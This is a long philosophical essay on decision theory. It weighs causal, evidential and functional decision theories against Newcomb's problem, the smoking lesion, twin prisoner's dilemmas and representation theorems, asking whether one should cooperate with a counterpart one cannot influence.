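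## Arguments about what an agent controls

A refuser who reasons this way judges acts, plans and policies by what they would affect, and she holds that none of them would affect her counterpart. Some philosophers argue that an agent can control things she doesn't cause, or that the refuser is wrong about what she is or what causation is. If they are right, a cooperator doesn't need to show that following her theory leads to better outcomes or that the theory recommends itself.

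### The dominance argument

The causalist's case for refusing in the two-world example has three premises:

1. You have no influence over whether your counterpart cooperates.
2. Whatever your counterpart does, you get 1 more by refusing than by cooperating.
3. If one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, and you have no influence over which state obtains, you should prefer that act.

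An evidentialist accepts the first two premises but denies the third. He would accept the third if it also required each state to be equally probable whichever act you choose, but then it wouldn't apply to your counterpart.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adapts the argument about the friend who has seen inside Newcomb's opaque box, replacing the friend with a better-informed version of yourself. An evidentialist has to say that deferring to her would be a mistake, because her choice would no longer be evidence about the box, while yours still is. This answer is consistent, but it means ignoring someone who shares your aims and knows more than you do.

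The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that also poses a problem for premise 3. Suppose you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and your payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that you would keep it down.

| | They guaranteed it | They did not |
|---|---|---|
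| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

You can't influence yesterday's events or the laws of nature, and raising your arm is better by $9 in either column, so by premise 3, you should raise it. But if you raise it, the past evidently didn't guarantee that you would keep it down, so you lose $1, whereas you win $1 if you keep it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down.

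He concludes that premise 3 needs a restriction. In his view, you should evaluate an act by considering the possibilities in which you perform it and everything your decision doesn't influence is as it actually is. This implies that you should use EDT on the assumption that those uninfluenced facts determine what you do, use CDT on the assumption that they don't, and average the results, weighted by your confidence in each assumption. Suppose p and q are the same on both assumptions, and let d be your confidence that the uninfluenced facts determine your act. Cooperating is then better than refusing by 0.5d − (1 − d), so you should cooperate if d is more than 2/3.

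Kment's argument gives an independent reason to doubt premise 3, because Ahmed's bet doesn't involve similar agents. It also applies to counterparts who merely resemble you. But it implies that two people with the same evidence about their counterparts should act differently if one of them thinks that a few random events in her brain influence her choices, which is an odd thing for cooperation to depend on. Causalists also may not need Kment's restriction. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) discusses related cases, in which CDT seems to recommend denying Newtonian physics however confident you are of it. The paper traces the problem to the usual method of working out what would happen if you acted differently, and proposes ways to repair that method while keeping CDT.

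### Control without causation

Suppose you are a deterministic computer program. Someone copies you perfectly and runs you and your copy in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. If you write "hello" on your board, "hello" appears on your copy's board too. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the boards differ, you will fail, whatever you try. Some defenders of acausal cooperation conclude that you control what your copy writes, even though you don't cause it.

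An outcome can be both settled in advance and under your control. If determinism is true, the past has fixed whether you will have a sandwich for lunch, and most of us still think lunch is up to you. Your copy's program has already fixed what it will write, but your program has also fixed what you will write, so this alone doesn't show that you can't control what your copy writes. The claim is that by choosing, you decide what was going to happen all along in both rooms, not that you change what your copy does, as you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice.

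This answers the objection about fixed outcomes, but a causalist can still explain why controlling lunch differs from controlling what your copy writes on its whiteboard. You control lunch because your decision helps to cause it. Your relation to your copy is symmetrical, so if you control your copy, it controls you in the same way. "Control" here means only that you are free to choose and that your choice and the copy's can't differ. A causalist can agree that you have this kind of control and still ask why it should affect what you do.

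A better argument relies on numbers instead of the word "control". Suppose you are 90% sure that your copy will refuse. CDT values cooperating at 3 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.7, but you know that if you cooperate, you will get 2. It seems strange to choose by a number that you would not expect to get. A causalist can answer that she uses the number only to compare two acts while holding the rest of the world fixed, not to forecast her payoff, and that refusing comes out 1 ahead whatever probability she starts from. This answer is coherent, but it makes "expected utility" a misleading name for what she calculates.

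Defenders of this kind of control think it survives small differences, such as a copying error or a hat of a different colour, as long as the two choices remain correlated. They admit that the feeling of control fades with an inexact copy. If you chose by counting the letters in a sentence you had just made up, an exact copy would still match you, but someone who merely thinks like you would not. They reply that the only correlation that matters is the one in the real choice, where something is at stake. That may be right, but the argument for cooperating with a similar agent is then the same as EDT's. The whiteboards add a further reason only when the counterpart is an exact copy.

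Some causalists have tried to get the same results through ordinary causation. If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating you, you might be the simulation, and taking one box might then cause the predictor to fill the box for the real you. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you are the simulation, you care only about what the real you receives, and you are 99% sure that both versions will take one box. CDT then values one-boxing at $995,005 and two-boxing at $495,505. This argument doesn't support cooperating with a distant counterpart. Even if you didn't know which of the two agents you were, cooperating would lower your payoff by 1 either way and cause no benefit to you.

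### Outcomes that cannot happen

With an exact copy, only two of the four cells in the payoff table can occur. *Fake Options in Newcomb's Problem* argues that the dispute over the boxes arises in a similar way, because two-boxers see four possible outcomes and one-boxers see two. In *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, Oesterheld (2017) asks how to settle a debate in which both sides find the basics obvious but disagree about them. A plausible place to start is the principle in his title, that impossible outcomes are irrelevant.

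To see why, change the payoffs for the two cells in which you and your copy act differently:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| You refuse | 1 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 in either column, so CDT recommends it. The outcomes that can occur still have the same payoffs, 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse. A CDT agent has therefore reversed her decision because the payoffs changed for two outcomes that she knows can't occur. This is hard to defend, and the argument doesn't rely on any special meaning of "control" or "cause".

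The difficulty is what "impossible" means. If you and your copy are deterministic, only one of the four outcomes is possible, and an agent who ignored all the others couldn't deliberate. The principle must therefore exclude only outcomes you can rule out before choosing. A causalist may reply that we often need to consider what would happen in cases we are sure won't arise. In her view, if you chose differently from what your program dictates, you would no longer match your copy, so the two cells where your choices differ describe what would happen.

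A comment on the LessWrong version of *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* points out that what is impossible depends on what the agent knows. In counterfactual mugging, winning the $10,000 becomes impossible only once she learns that the coin landed tails. The comment suggests restricting the principle to outcomes that are impossible when she decides. The restricted principle supports cooperating with a copy but not paying the mugger, so it is more useful to a follower of EDT than of UDT.

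The argument also fails if the copy is imperfect. If there is one chance in a thousand that you and your copy act differently, all four outcomes are possible. You could give the unlikely outcomes very little weight, but if you do so by weighting each outcome by its probability given your act, you are using EDT's formula, which the argument was supposed to support.

### The agent as an algorithm

FDT's defenders say that you and your copy share a decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe its role using the distinction between types and tokens. If you write the word "cat" twice, you have written two tokens of one type. In these terms, a CDT agent imagines changing one token, whereas an FDT agent imagines changing the type.

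This covers more than exact copies, since two agents with different bodies and histories could run the same decision procedure. But most agents who resemble you will run a somewhat different procedure, and the type-token distinction doesn't determine how much of their behaviour should change when you imagine changing yours.

One could argue that you are the algorithm, so your counterpart's cooperation is one of your own acts, which nobody doubts you control. But a causalist thinks of herself as one agent in a particular place, and can describe her counterpart as someone else who uses the same procedure. Redefining "I" doesn't give her a reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares don't depend on this redefinition or take a position on what mathematical objects are. They claim only that an agent should imagine changes in everything that depends on her procedure's output.

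One of their reasons is that CDT seems to require an agent to imagine something incoherent, namely her physical act changing while her decision function behaves as before. Schwarz denies this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that when a causalist considers what would happen if she took one box, she imagines a situation in which her decision function outputs one-boxing.

Suppose that your procedure outputs "refuse", your exact copy runs the same procedure, and your copy refuses. If you imagine cooperating because your procedure tells you to, you can't keep all three facts. A causalist keeps the copy's refusal and imagines that you and the copy run different procedures. An FDT agent keeps the shared procedure and imagines that it outputs "cooperate", so the copy cooperates too. Both imagine something false, as we always do when we consider acts we won't perform, so consistency alone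 doesn't favour FDT. If anything, the causalist has the easier task, because two agents could have run different procedures, but a given procedure could not have had a different output.

### Supposing that a mathematical fact is false

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes a logical sentence and gives the probabilities of everything else supposing that sentence is true, but they admit it isn't clear how to define one. They also explain why an agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure. Newcomb's predictor examines the procedure the agent actually uses, so she would still have to imagine that procedure producing a different output.

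Schwarz thinks the problem is more serious than they suggest. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If we do the same here, supposing that your procedure refuses implies that your counterpart refuses, that your counterpart cooperates, and anything else. An agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of the axioms that rule it out also no longer has coherent probabilities. She must also decide whether the procedure's answers to other problems stay the same. If they don't, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

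*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach that uses graphical models and another that uses proof search. Proof search could go wrong when an agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if my procedure refuses, I get 0". Once she can prove that her procedure cooperates, she can also prove that if it refuses, she gets a billion, because a false statement implies everything.

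Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. This reply is fair while the answer is unknown. But an agent who doesn't yet know what her procedure will output could just ask what each possible output would be evidence for. That would make FDT a kind of EDT, and FDT would again need a way to exclude correlations like the one between smoking and the lesion.

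Schwarz suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses this." This could be true, so it avoids the problem of supposing something mathematically impossible, but it doesn't settle whether to cooperate. You get EDT's answer if you treat being that kind of agent as evidence about your counterpart, but if you consider only what being that kind of agent causes, your counterpart's choice stays the same.

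Schwarz's other objection is that FDT takes too much outside the agent into account. Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having a child. A commenter replied that if every ancestor reasoned this way, the story would be inconsistent, because the first of them would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant a father who probably, but not certainly, chose as you will, which makes the case possible.

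The case matters for distant cooperation because you can't influence your father's choice or your counterpart's, yet under FDT you imagine both changing with your own. An important difference is that you already know what your father did. An EDT agent would use this knowledge and remain childless, while still cooperating with a counterpart whose choice she doesn't know. So someone who finds FDT's advice about children absurd can cooperate without inconsistency, but she needs a reason other than FDT.

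Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdicts from neutral premises. FDT's idea of a shared procedure is substantive and explains why exact copies are special, but not why an agent should imagine changing the procedure instead of her own act. Until someone can identify the relevant dependence independently of the verdicts, critics may suspect that FDT's defenders are choosing it to get the verdicts they want.

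### A causalist who takes one box

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to reach one of those verdicts without giving up CDT. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but had come to find it self-pitying to complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. He argues that decision theorists have neglected the difference between an act and the decision that causes it.

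His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow at noon. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours, and a brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink it to get the money. But by noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this tonight, it seems you can't form the intention.

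Spohn replies that this assumes you will really decide at noon, when the scientist asked you to decide before midnight. The scanner would detect that earlier decision, and the decision would also cause you to drink the toxin the next day without reconsidering. A causalist can compare these effects in the ordinary way and decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. The scan result and the drinking are correlated because the decision causes both, so the later act doesn't have to cause the earlier scan result.

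Spohn proposes the same structure for Newcomb's problem. Ellery Eells had already suggested that some unknown factor causes both your decision and the prediction. If so, once you know your decision, your act gives you no further evidence about what the box contains, so you should take both boxes. In Spohn's version, your decision causes both the prediction and the act. He compares this with a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer. You would then have a causal reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

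It is less clear how your decision could have influenced a prediction that the predictor made before you heard about the boxes. Spohn answers that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when you deliberate, just as you may have believed that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked you. He admits that this may be a weak point. People do sometimes find that they had already made up their minds, but a two-boxer may discover that she was always committed to taking both boxes, and Spohn doesn't show how she could now change what she was committed to earlier.

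A causalist has to concede less to accept Spohn's argument than any of the others, because every arrow in his full diagrams represents ordinary causation. For the same reason, the argument can't support cooperation with a distant counterpart. It could justify cooperating with an exact copy made after you became committed to cooperating, since your commitment would help cause the copy's choice. But if your counterpart developed separately, no decision of yours causes what they do, no matter how early you made it or how closely they resemble you.

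### Whether causation depends on deliberation

In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) question the concept of causation that causalists rely on. They ask whether A counts as a cause of B because doing A is a rational way to get B, whereas we usually think that doing A to get B is rational because A causes B.

Price and Liu start from an example that Michael Dummett published in 1954. He imagines finding that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thinks it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", even though someone has already filled and sealed the envelope. Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by supposing that each "Click!" costs him tuppence. A causalist will say that he wastes his money every time. In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causation",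 but ten years later he was willing to call such cases backward causation. If he is right to call them causation, then CDT also recommends paying the tuppence.

A causalist would object that this isn't real causation. Price and Liu argue that she then faces a dilemma. She could define causation without mentioning rational action, for example by requiring that causes not come after their effects. But then she has to explain why rational people should care about causation in that sense when ignoring it would make them richer. Or she could define causation by its role in rational action. But then she can't use causal facts to show that paying for a "Click!" is irrational, because she must know whether it is irrational before she can know the causal facts.

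The causalist might point out that if Dummett had not said "Click!", the envelope would still have contained no bill, and he would have saved tuppence. Price and Liu reply that an evidentialist can dispute this too, by saying that there would have been a bill. The causalist also can't simply stipulate that causation works normally in the example, because Price and Liu are asking whether the normal notion of causation should guide action in such strange cases.

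Price and Liu support their view with an analogy. Normally, if a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, we should be 50% confident that it will. But if a trustworthy crystal ball shows it landing tails, nobody thinks we should bet on heads at even odds. Some philosophers say that chance is the wrong guide here, and others say that the chance isn't really 50%, but they agree about the bet. Price and Liu think we should treat causation in the same way, and they compare two-boxers to someone who ignores the crystal ball. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a crystal ball tells you how the coin will land before you bet, and two-boxers are happy to use information they already have. They object only to choosing an act for the sake of the evidence it would provide.

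The dilemma challenges a causalist who thinks her view needs no defence. But she can ask an evidentialist why probabilities conditional on an act should guide action, which is no easier to explain. Price and Liu would point to the results, since people who say "Click!" end up richer. This is the argument from success again, and the causalist can again reply that cooperators were lucky to have the counterparts they did. If causation depends on what it is rational to do, we can't show that cooperating is rational by calling it a cause of your counterpart's cooperation.

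Their view covers more than exact copies, but it doesn't count every correlation. In a case like the smoking lesion, people who would otherwise smoke but abstain to make cancer less likely have the hidden condition just as often as smokers do. They don't get cancer less often, so even an evidentialist can agree that their plan doesn't work. Price and Liu's imagined evidentialist accepts such explanations as long as they don't assume the causal claims in dispute.

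We can ask the same question about distant cooperation. Suppose some people cooperate only because they think their choice is evidence about what their counterparts choose. If their counterparts cooperate no more often than other people's do, these cooperators each lose 1 and gain nothing. If their counterparts do cooperate more often, Price and Liu's evidentialist can claim that the policy works. Dummett could check his policy by opening his letters, but a cooperator will never see how her counterpart chose. She has to rely on whatever reasons she has for thinking that this line of thought, and not just a generous temperament, leads both of them to the same choice.

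## Intuitions about cases and where reasons stop

A cooperator might stop looking for an argument and say that she obviously should cooperate with an exact copy of herself. If she is right, CDT is wrong. She might compare herself to a scientist who rejects a theory because it conflicts with an observation.

Philosophers call the careful version of this method reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term. You start with judgments about particular cases and general principles that seem plausible. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, you revise whichever you trust less. For example, you might think that you should never give something up for an outcome you can't affect, and also that you should cooperate with your copy. If you are more confident that you should cooperate, you could restrict the principle to dealings with agents who aren't your copies, and then check what it implies in other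 cases. You continue until your principles and judgments all fit together and, on the usual account, support each other.

### Two verdicts that neither CDT nor EDT combines

The judgment about the copy has to fit with a judgment about the Smoking Lesion, a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. The case comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher's suggestion in the 1950s that a gene might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often.

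Suppose that you lose 1 unit of pleasure if you abstain and that being free of the lesion is worth 3, the same payoffs as in the two-world example. You think you are 80% likely to be free of the lesion if you abstain and 30% likely if you smoke. The evidential expected utility is then 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 for abstaining and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for smoking, so EDT on its simplest reading recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining won't remove the lesion and leaves you worse off by 1 whether you have it or not.

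DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, reports the strong intuition, which he thinks most people share, that you should smoke. He feels just as strongly that he should cooperate with a copy of himself. Neither CDT nor the simplest version of EDT gives both answers:

| | Smoking Lesion | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | smoke | refuse |
| EDT, simplest reading | abstain | cooperate |
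| FDT | smoke | cooperate |
| The intuitive verdicts | smoke | cooperate |

So anyone who treats these verdicts as data has a counterexample to each of the two oldest theories. An evidentialist may still be able to recommend smoking by appealing to the evidence the smoker already has from her urge, but a causalist has no equally simple way to recommend cooperating with the copy.

Your copy is certain to match you, whereas the lesion is only correlated with smoking. To test whether this explains why you would cooperate in one case and smoke in the other, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody without it does. Abstaining now goes with a payoff of 2 and smoking with a payoff of 0, the same payoffs that go with cooperating and refusing in the copy case. If you still think you should smoke, certainty doesn't explain why you would cooperate, and if you now think you should abstain,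 you can no longer say that it is foolish to act for the sake of good news.

FDT gives both intuitive answers, but this is weak evidence for it, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that would do so. People with different intuitions are also easy to find. Brad Armendt's dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and Fisher's smoking gene as well-known "causal counterexamples" to theories that maximise conditional expected utility. Critics who used the dilemma this way thought EDT was wrong to recommend cooperating. People now use a dilemma with a copy of oneself as a counterexample to CDT, because they think CDT is wrong to recommend refusing to cooperate.

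### A verdict is a claim about reasons

DiGiovanni thinks testing decision theories against verdicts about cases gets things backwards. He imagines a clever friend who spent the weekend playing a new dice game at a casino. The friend couldn't work out the odds because the rules were too complicated, but playing seemed like the obvious thing to do, so the friend concludes that winning must be likely. This is absurd because the odds should have guided the decision to play. A good reason to play would have been that the game costs $1 and pays $3 when a fair die lands on an even number, so a player gains 50 cents on average.

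His argument against relying on verdicts goes roughly as follows:

1. A reason for an act is something about the situation that makes the act worth choosing.
2. The verdict that you should cooperate is just the claim that you have decisive reasons to cooperate.
3. So if anything justifies cooperating, those reasons do, and the verdict adds nothing to them.
4. So a theory gains no direct support from agreeing with the verdict.

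In his view, verdicts are still useful for finding possible reasons, which we then have to judge on their own merits. He finds two that might explain the verdict about the copy. One is that evidential expected values are the ones that matter. The other is that you can in some sense bring about what your copy does without physically causing it. The verdict about smoking seems to come from the thought that deciding isn't about "managing the news", meaning choosing acts to get evidence of good outcomes.

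These reasons are hard to reconcile. DiGiovanni observes that cooperating because your copy will then certainly cooperate also sounds like managing the news. So he asks whether the guaranteed match could matter in some other way. If it couldn't, and there were strong independent arguments for EDT, he might accept managing the news and stop trusting his intuition about smoking. He would not adopt FDT's view of the agent as an algorithm merely because it lets him cooperate.

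People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, some were one-boxers, but few of those were evidentialists. Counting every one-boxer as support for EDT would include people who reject its reasoning.

The step from 3 to 4 is questionable, because a reason to cooperate is different from a reason to believe a theory. Your certainty that 7 and 5 make 12 is a good reason to reject a method of addition that gives 13, even though your certainty doesn't make the sum 12. Similarly, the verdict about the copy might be evidence against CDT even though it isn't a reason to cooperate.

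DiGiovanni accepts that a strong intuition could be evidence of reasons we haven't found yet, but then we need to know how reliable such intuitions are. A verdict about a copy is hard to check, unlike a sum, which we can check by counting. When reasons are easy to put into words, we often notice an intuition and soon see what lies behind it, so we get quick feedback. We get much less feedback about reasons that take years to articulate, and DiGiovanni struggles to think of many examples. An intuition would also deserve trust if similar ones had a good record of predicting reasons that people found later. He says he would take well-designed studies of this seriously, but he hasn't seen anyone point to such a record.

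The split over Newcomb's problem supports him. If the problem has a right answer, a large share of philosophers have reached a verdict that doesn't track the best reasons. More people may agree about cooperating with an exact copy. But most of us have learned that we benefit from cooperating with people like ourselves, since they notice and return the favour. If the intuition comes from this, it is weak evidence about a copy who can't do either.

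### Coherence and axioms

A coherentist would reply that DiGiovanni assumes support can only run from reasons to verdicts. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, so verdicts and principles can support each other. DiGiovanni cites Tanja Rechnitzer's analysis of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. The easiest way to make the beliefs in her example consistent would be to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley. Rechnitzer rejects this because the judgment that he may turn it has a lot of credibility of its own.

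DiGiovanni answers that even if coherentism is true, only reasons can support one another. A verdict can't contribute anything, because it is only a claim that there are reasons. He has no objection to moving back and forth between cases and principles to discover reasons, though he would rather not call this reflective equilibrium.

DiGiovanni's answer won't satisfy every coherentist. Some may think that a belief counts for something just because they hold it firmly after reflection, whatever it is about. Alston defended perception in a similar way. DiGiovanni grants that seeming to see a table can justify believing there is one, but he thinks verdicts are different because a verdict is itself a claim about reasons, and seeing a table is not. That difference shows why we should look for the reasons behind a verdict, but it is less clear that the verdict counts for nothing until we find them.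 Even so, a coherentist who cooperates has little to say to one who refuses, because both can have perfectly coherent beliefs.

One can also take cooperation with a copy as an axiom, a view DiGiovanni attributes to a forum writer known as SMK. SMK agrees that no neutral measure of performance can determine which theory is best, but requires any good theory to recommend cooperating with a copy.

If the twin is an exact copy, both EDT and FDT meet this requirement. SMK's post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers twins who differ slightly. Real agents can only approximate an ideal theory, and they will do it in different ways. One might estimate expected utilities by random sampling while another relies on rules of thumb. Because they run different procedures, an FDT agent who imagines changing her own output holds the other's choice fixed, so she defects. But both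 are trying to do what the same ideal theory recommends, so their choices are still correlated. An updateless agent who uses conditional probabilities takes this correlation into account and cooperates if it is strong enough, which is why SMK prefers that agent's theory.

This extension makes the axiom more relevant to distant counterparts, who will rarely be exact copies, but it also makes the twins more like the smoker. The twins' choices are correlated because both depend on the same ideal theory, just as smoking and cancer are correlated because both depend on the lesion. Someone who wants to cooperate with the imperfect twin and also smoke has to explain why the shared theory matters and the lesion does not. SMK mentions Troll Bridge, a logical version of the Smoking Lesion in which people usually think the causal version of the theory gives the right answer, but draws no firm conclusion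 from it.

DiGiovanni would ask a defender of the axiom what makes cooperating worth choosing. If she can answer, we should examine her answer, and she no longer needs the axiom. If she can't, and has no evidence that her intuition predicts good reasons, she has only a strong feeling that she should cooperate. Someone who refuses to cooperate can take it as an axiom that you should never give something up for an outcome you don't affect, and he may feel just as strongly about it.

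### What a basic reason would be

DiGiovanni accepts that some reasons need justifying themselves. If you donate to a charity because you expect it to do good, we can ask why you expect that. But he thinks other reasons may be compelling in themselves and need no further support, although they could still turn out to be wrong. His example is that if A would certainly cause better consequences than B, you should prefer A.

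Taken literally, this example supports refusing. In the two-world example, you are certain that refusing causes you to keep 1 unit and that cooperating causes nothing good for you. An evidentialist would have to change the wording so that you should prefer A if you are certain that things will go better given that you choose A. Each side can therefore start from a reason that seems to need no support:

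- Causal: choose what brings about the best effects.
- Evidential: choose what is best conditional on choosing it.

The causal principle fits the idea that we act in order to change things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Brian Hedden's view that CDT is really about which option would have a good outcome if you chose it, not which has good effects. He would rename it counterfactual decision theory, though Gallow thinks this unnecessary. Hedden's wording may be more accurate, but it helps the refuser less, because an evidentialist can say that your copy would have cooperated if you had.

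Other arguments for CDT don't depend on verdicts about cases. According to the encyclopedia, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. This generalises the worry about EDT agents who pay to avoid learning things. Bacon showed in 2022 that only following CDT maximises the expectation of actual value. He takes this to be the basic quantity that should guide action, but an evidentialist can deny that it is.

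The evidential principle is simpler. You can apply it without knowing what causation is, which is partly why the philosopher Richard Jeffrey left causation out of his theory. But a simple theory can be wrong, as alphabetical decision theory shows. DiGiovanni also mentions Joe Carlsmith's argument about what it means for a choice to make a difference. If physics fixes both the past and the future, it may be no stranger to think of yourself as making a difference to the past than to the future. A causalist can reply that the two differ in the way that matters, because your choices are among the causes of the future but not of the past. This reply won't persuade someone who doubts that causation is what matters.

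It is hard to find anything more basic that would justify either the causal or the evidential principle. When pressed, a causalist says that good news about a counterpart does you no good unless you caused it, and an evidentialist says that you should care about how things will be if you choose an act, whatever the connection between the act and the outcome. Both come close to restating their principles. Ordinary experience helps little, because the two principles nearly always recommend the same act. We may have learned to trust one only because it usually agrees with the other, and the cases where they agree can't show us which one.

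### Why representation theorems don't settle it

Decision theorists often support expected utility theory with representation theorems. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign her probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One such condition is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. This looks like a promising way to justify a decision theory, because the conditions don't mention Newcomb's problem or copies of the agent.

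In Savage's theorem, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. The theorem doesn't settle how to divide up the states in the two-world example. Suppose you are 90% confident that your counterpart will do whatever you do. If the states are "my counterpart cooperates" and "my counterpart refuses", refusing is better by 1 in both. If they are "we act alike" and "we act differently", cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, while refusing is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

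We get opposite answers because each set of states is independent of your act in only one sense. You can't influence whether your counterpart cooperates, but your act is evidence about it. Your act affects whether the two of you act alike, because your counterpart's choice stays the same whatever you do. But it isn't evidence about this, since the probability that you act alike is 90% either way. We must decide which kind of independence matters before we can apply Savage's theorem.

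Jeffrey avoided this problem with a theorem based on mathematics by Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent has preferences among propositions, including ones about what she will do. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability given that it is true. *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Michael Titelbaum, presents Jeffrey's theory as an improvement on Savage's because it applies even when the states depend probabilistically on the acts. Applied to acts, Jeffrey's formula is the same as EDT's. But a causalist can accept that the formula measures how welcome it would be to learn that you had cooperated, and still deny that you should choose by it. Armendt later proved a representation theorem for CDT.

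James Joyce's theorem of 1999 covers both theories. The encyclopedia explains that it yields EDT or CDT depending on how we interpret the probability in the formula, which is the probability of a state on the supposition that you perform an act. There are at least two ways to suppose something. For example, say that you are undecided about whether to cooperate and assign these probabilities, which fit p = 0.8 and q = 0.3:

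| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| You refuse | 0.15 | 0.35 |

An evidentialist supposes that you cooperate by discarding the bottom row and scaling up the top one, so the probability that your counterpart cooperates becomes 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. A causalist instead moves each probability in the bottom row to the most similar possibility in which you cooperate, which for her is the one directly above, where your counterpart acts as before. The probability that your counterpart cooperates is then 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, and it is the same if she supposes that you refuse. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.4 and refusing 0.9 by the evidentialist's method, while the causalist's method gives 0.65 for cooperating and 1.65 for refusing.

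Joyce's theorem doesn't favour either method. We could add a condition on preferences that only one method satisfies, but we would have to defend it, and the defence would probably appeal to one of the two basic principles.

These theorems also have a more general limit. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has good evidence that a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, but is so confused about bets that her preferences fit a probability of 60%. Her preferences may still be consistent, so a theorem that defines her probabilities by her preferences doesn't rule them out. DiGiovanni objects to deriving values from preferences at all, because he thinks our values should be our reasons for our preferences.

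### What to say to someone who disagrees

Suppose two people understand all these arguments, make no mistakes about probability, and still differ over which principle is basic. A realist about decision theory thinks one theory is correct whatever anyone believes, so she must think at least one of the two is wrong. If she favours EDT, she can tell a refuser he is making a mistake, but she may have no further reason to give him. She also has to explain how reflection led her to the truth and him away from it. Unless she can find an error in his reasoning, their disagreement should make her less confident in her own.

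An anti-realist denies that there is any such fact to discover. The forum essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares debates about decision theories to debates about programming languages. Asking which is best makes sense only once we say what we want it for, and the essay lists eight things "better" could mean. For example, CDT does better if we imagine that a miracle overrides your brain at the moment of choice while everything else stays the same, because refusing then leaves you 1 ahead. EDT does better, by 1.4 to 0.9, if we compare how people who actually choose each act fare. We could also ask which theory a programmer should build into an agent, and the answer might differ again. The essay argues that once we have settled on one of these meanings, nothing important is left to debate.

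It also warns against relying on our usual ideas about choice in strange cases. If you fall off the Empire State Building, a "Floating Decision Theory" that recommends floating gently to the ground isn't better than its rivals, because you can't float. According to the essay, Newcomb's problem contains a similar confusion, since it treats taking one or two boxes as a free choice while assuming that a predictor can already tell what you will do. One commenter replied that decision theory is only about how to choose among the options you have, and that floating would be the right choice if you were wearing flying boots. This seems right, but it leaves open what counts as an option when you face a perfect predictor.

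Another commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had several useful ways of thinking about materials, and none may have seemed best, but chemistry turned out to be far better than all of them. Progress in decision theory could likewise produce a theory far better than the current ones, although a better theory of materials makes predictions that anyone can test. A third commenter thought that people who argue about whether EDT gives us reason to cooperate across the multiverse seem to be arguing about an independent fact rather than about which tool is useful.

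That is a problem for an anti-realist who wants to continue this argument. She can still correct a refuser's calculations, point out that two of his verdicts conflict, or tell him what follows from whichever meaning of "better" he cares about. But if he cares only about what he causes, she can't call him mistaken. She also has to decide whether to cooperate herself, and she can't learn which meaning to use from a list of eight.

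We could try to choose a meaning by looking at how people use the idea of rationality. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* agrees that arguments from intuition give us no strong reason to prefer either CDT or its own theory, a revised version of Gauthier's. It defends its theory on the grounds that the theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. How people use the notion is an empirical question. However, if we use it mainly to advise and judge people we deal with, we may learn little from the answer about agents we will never meet.

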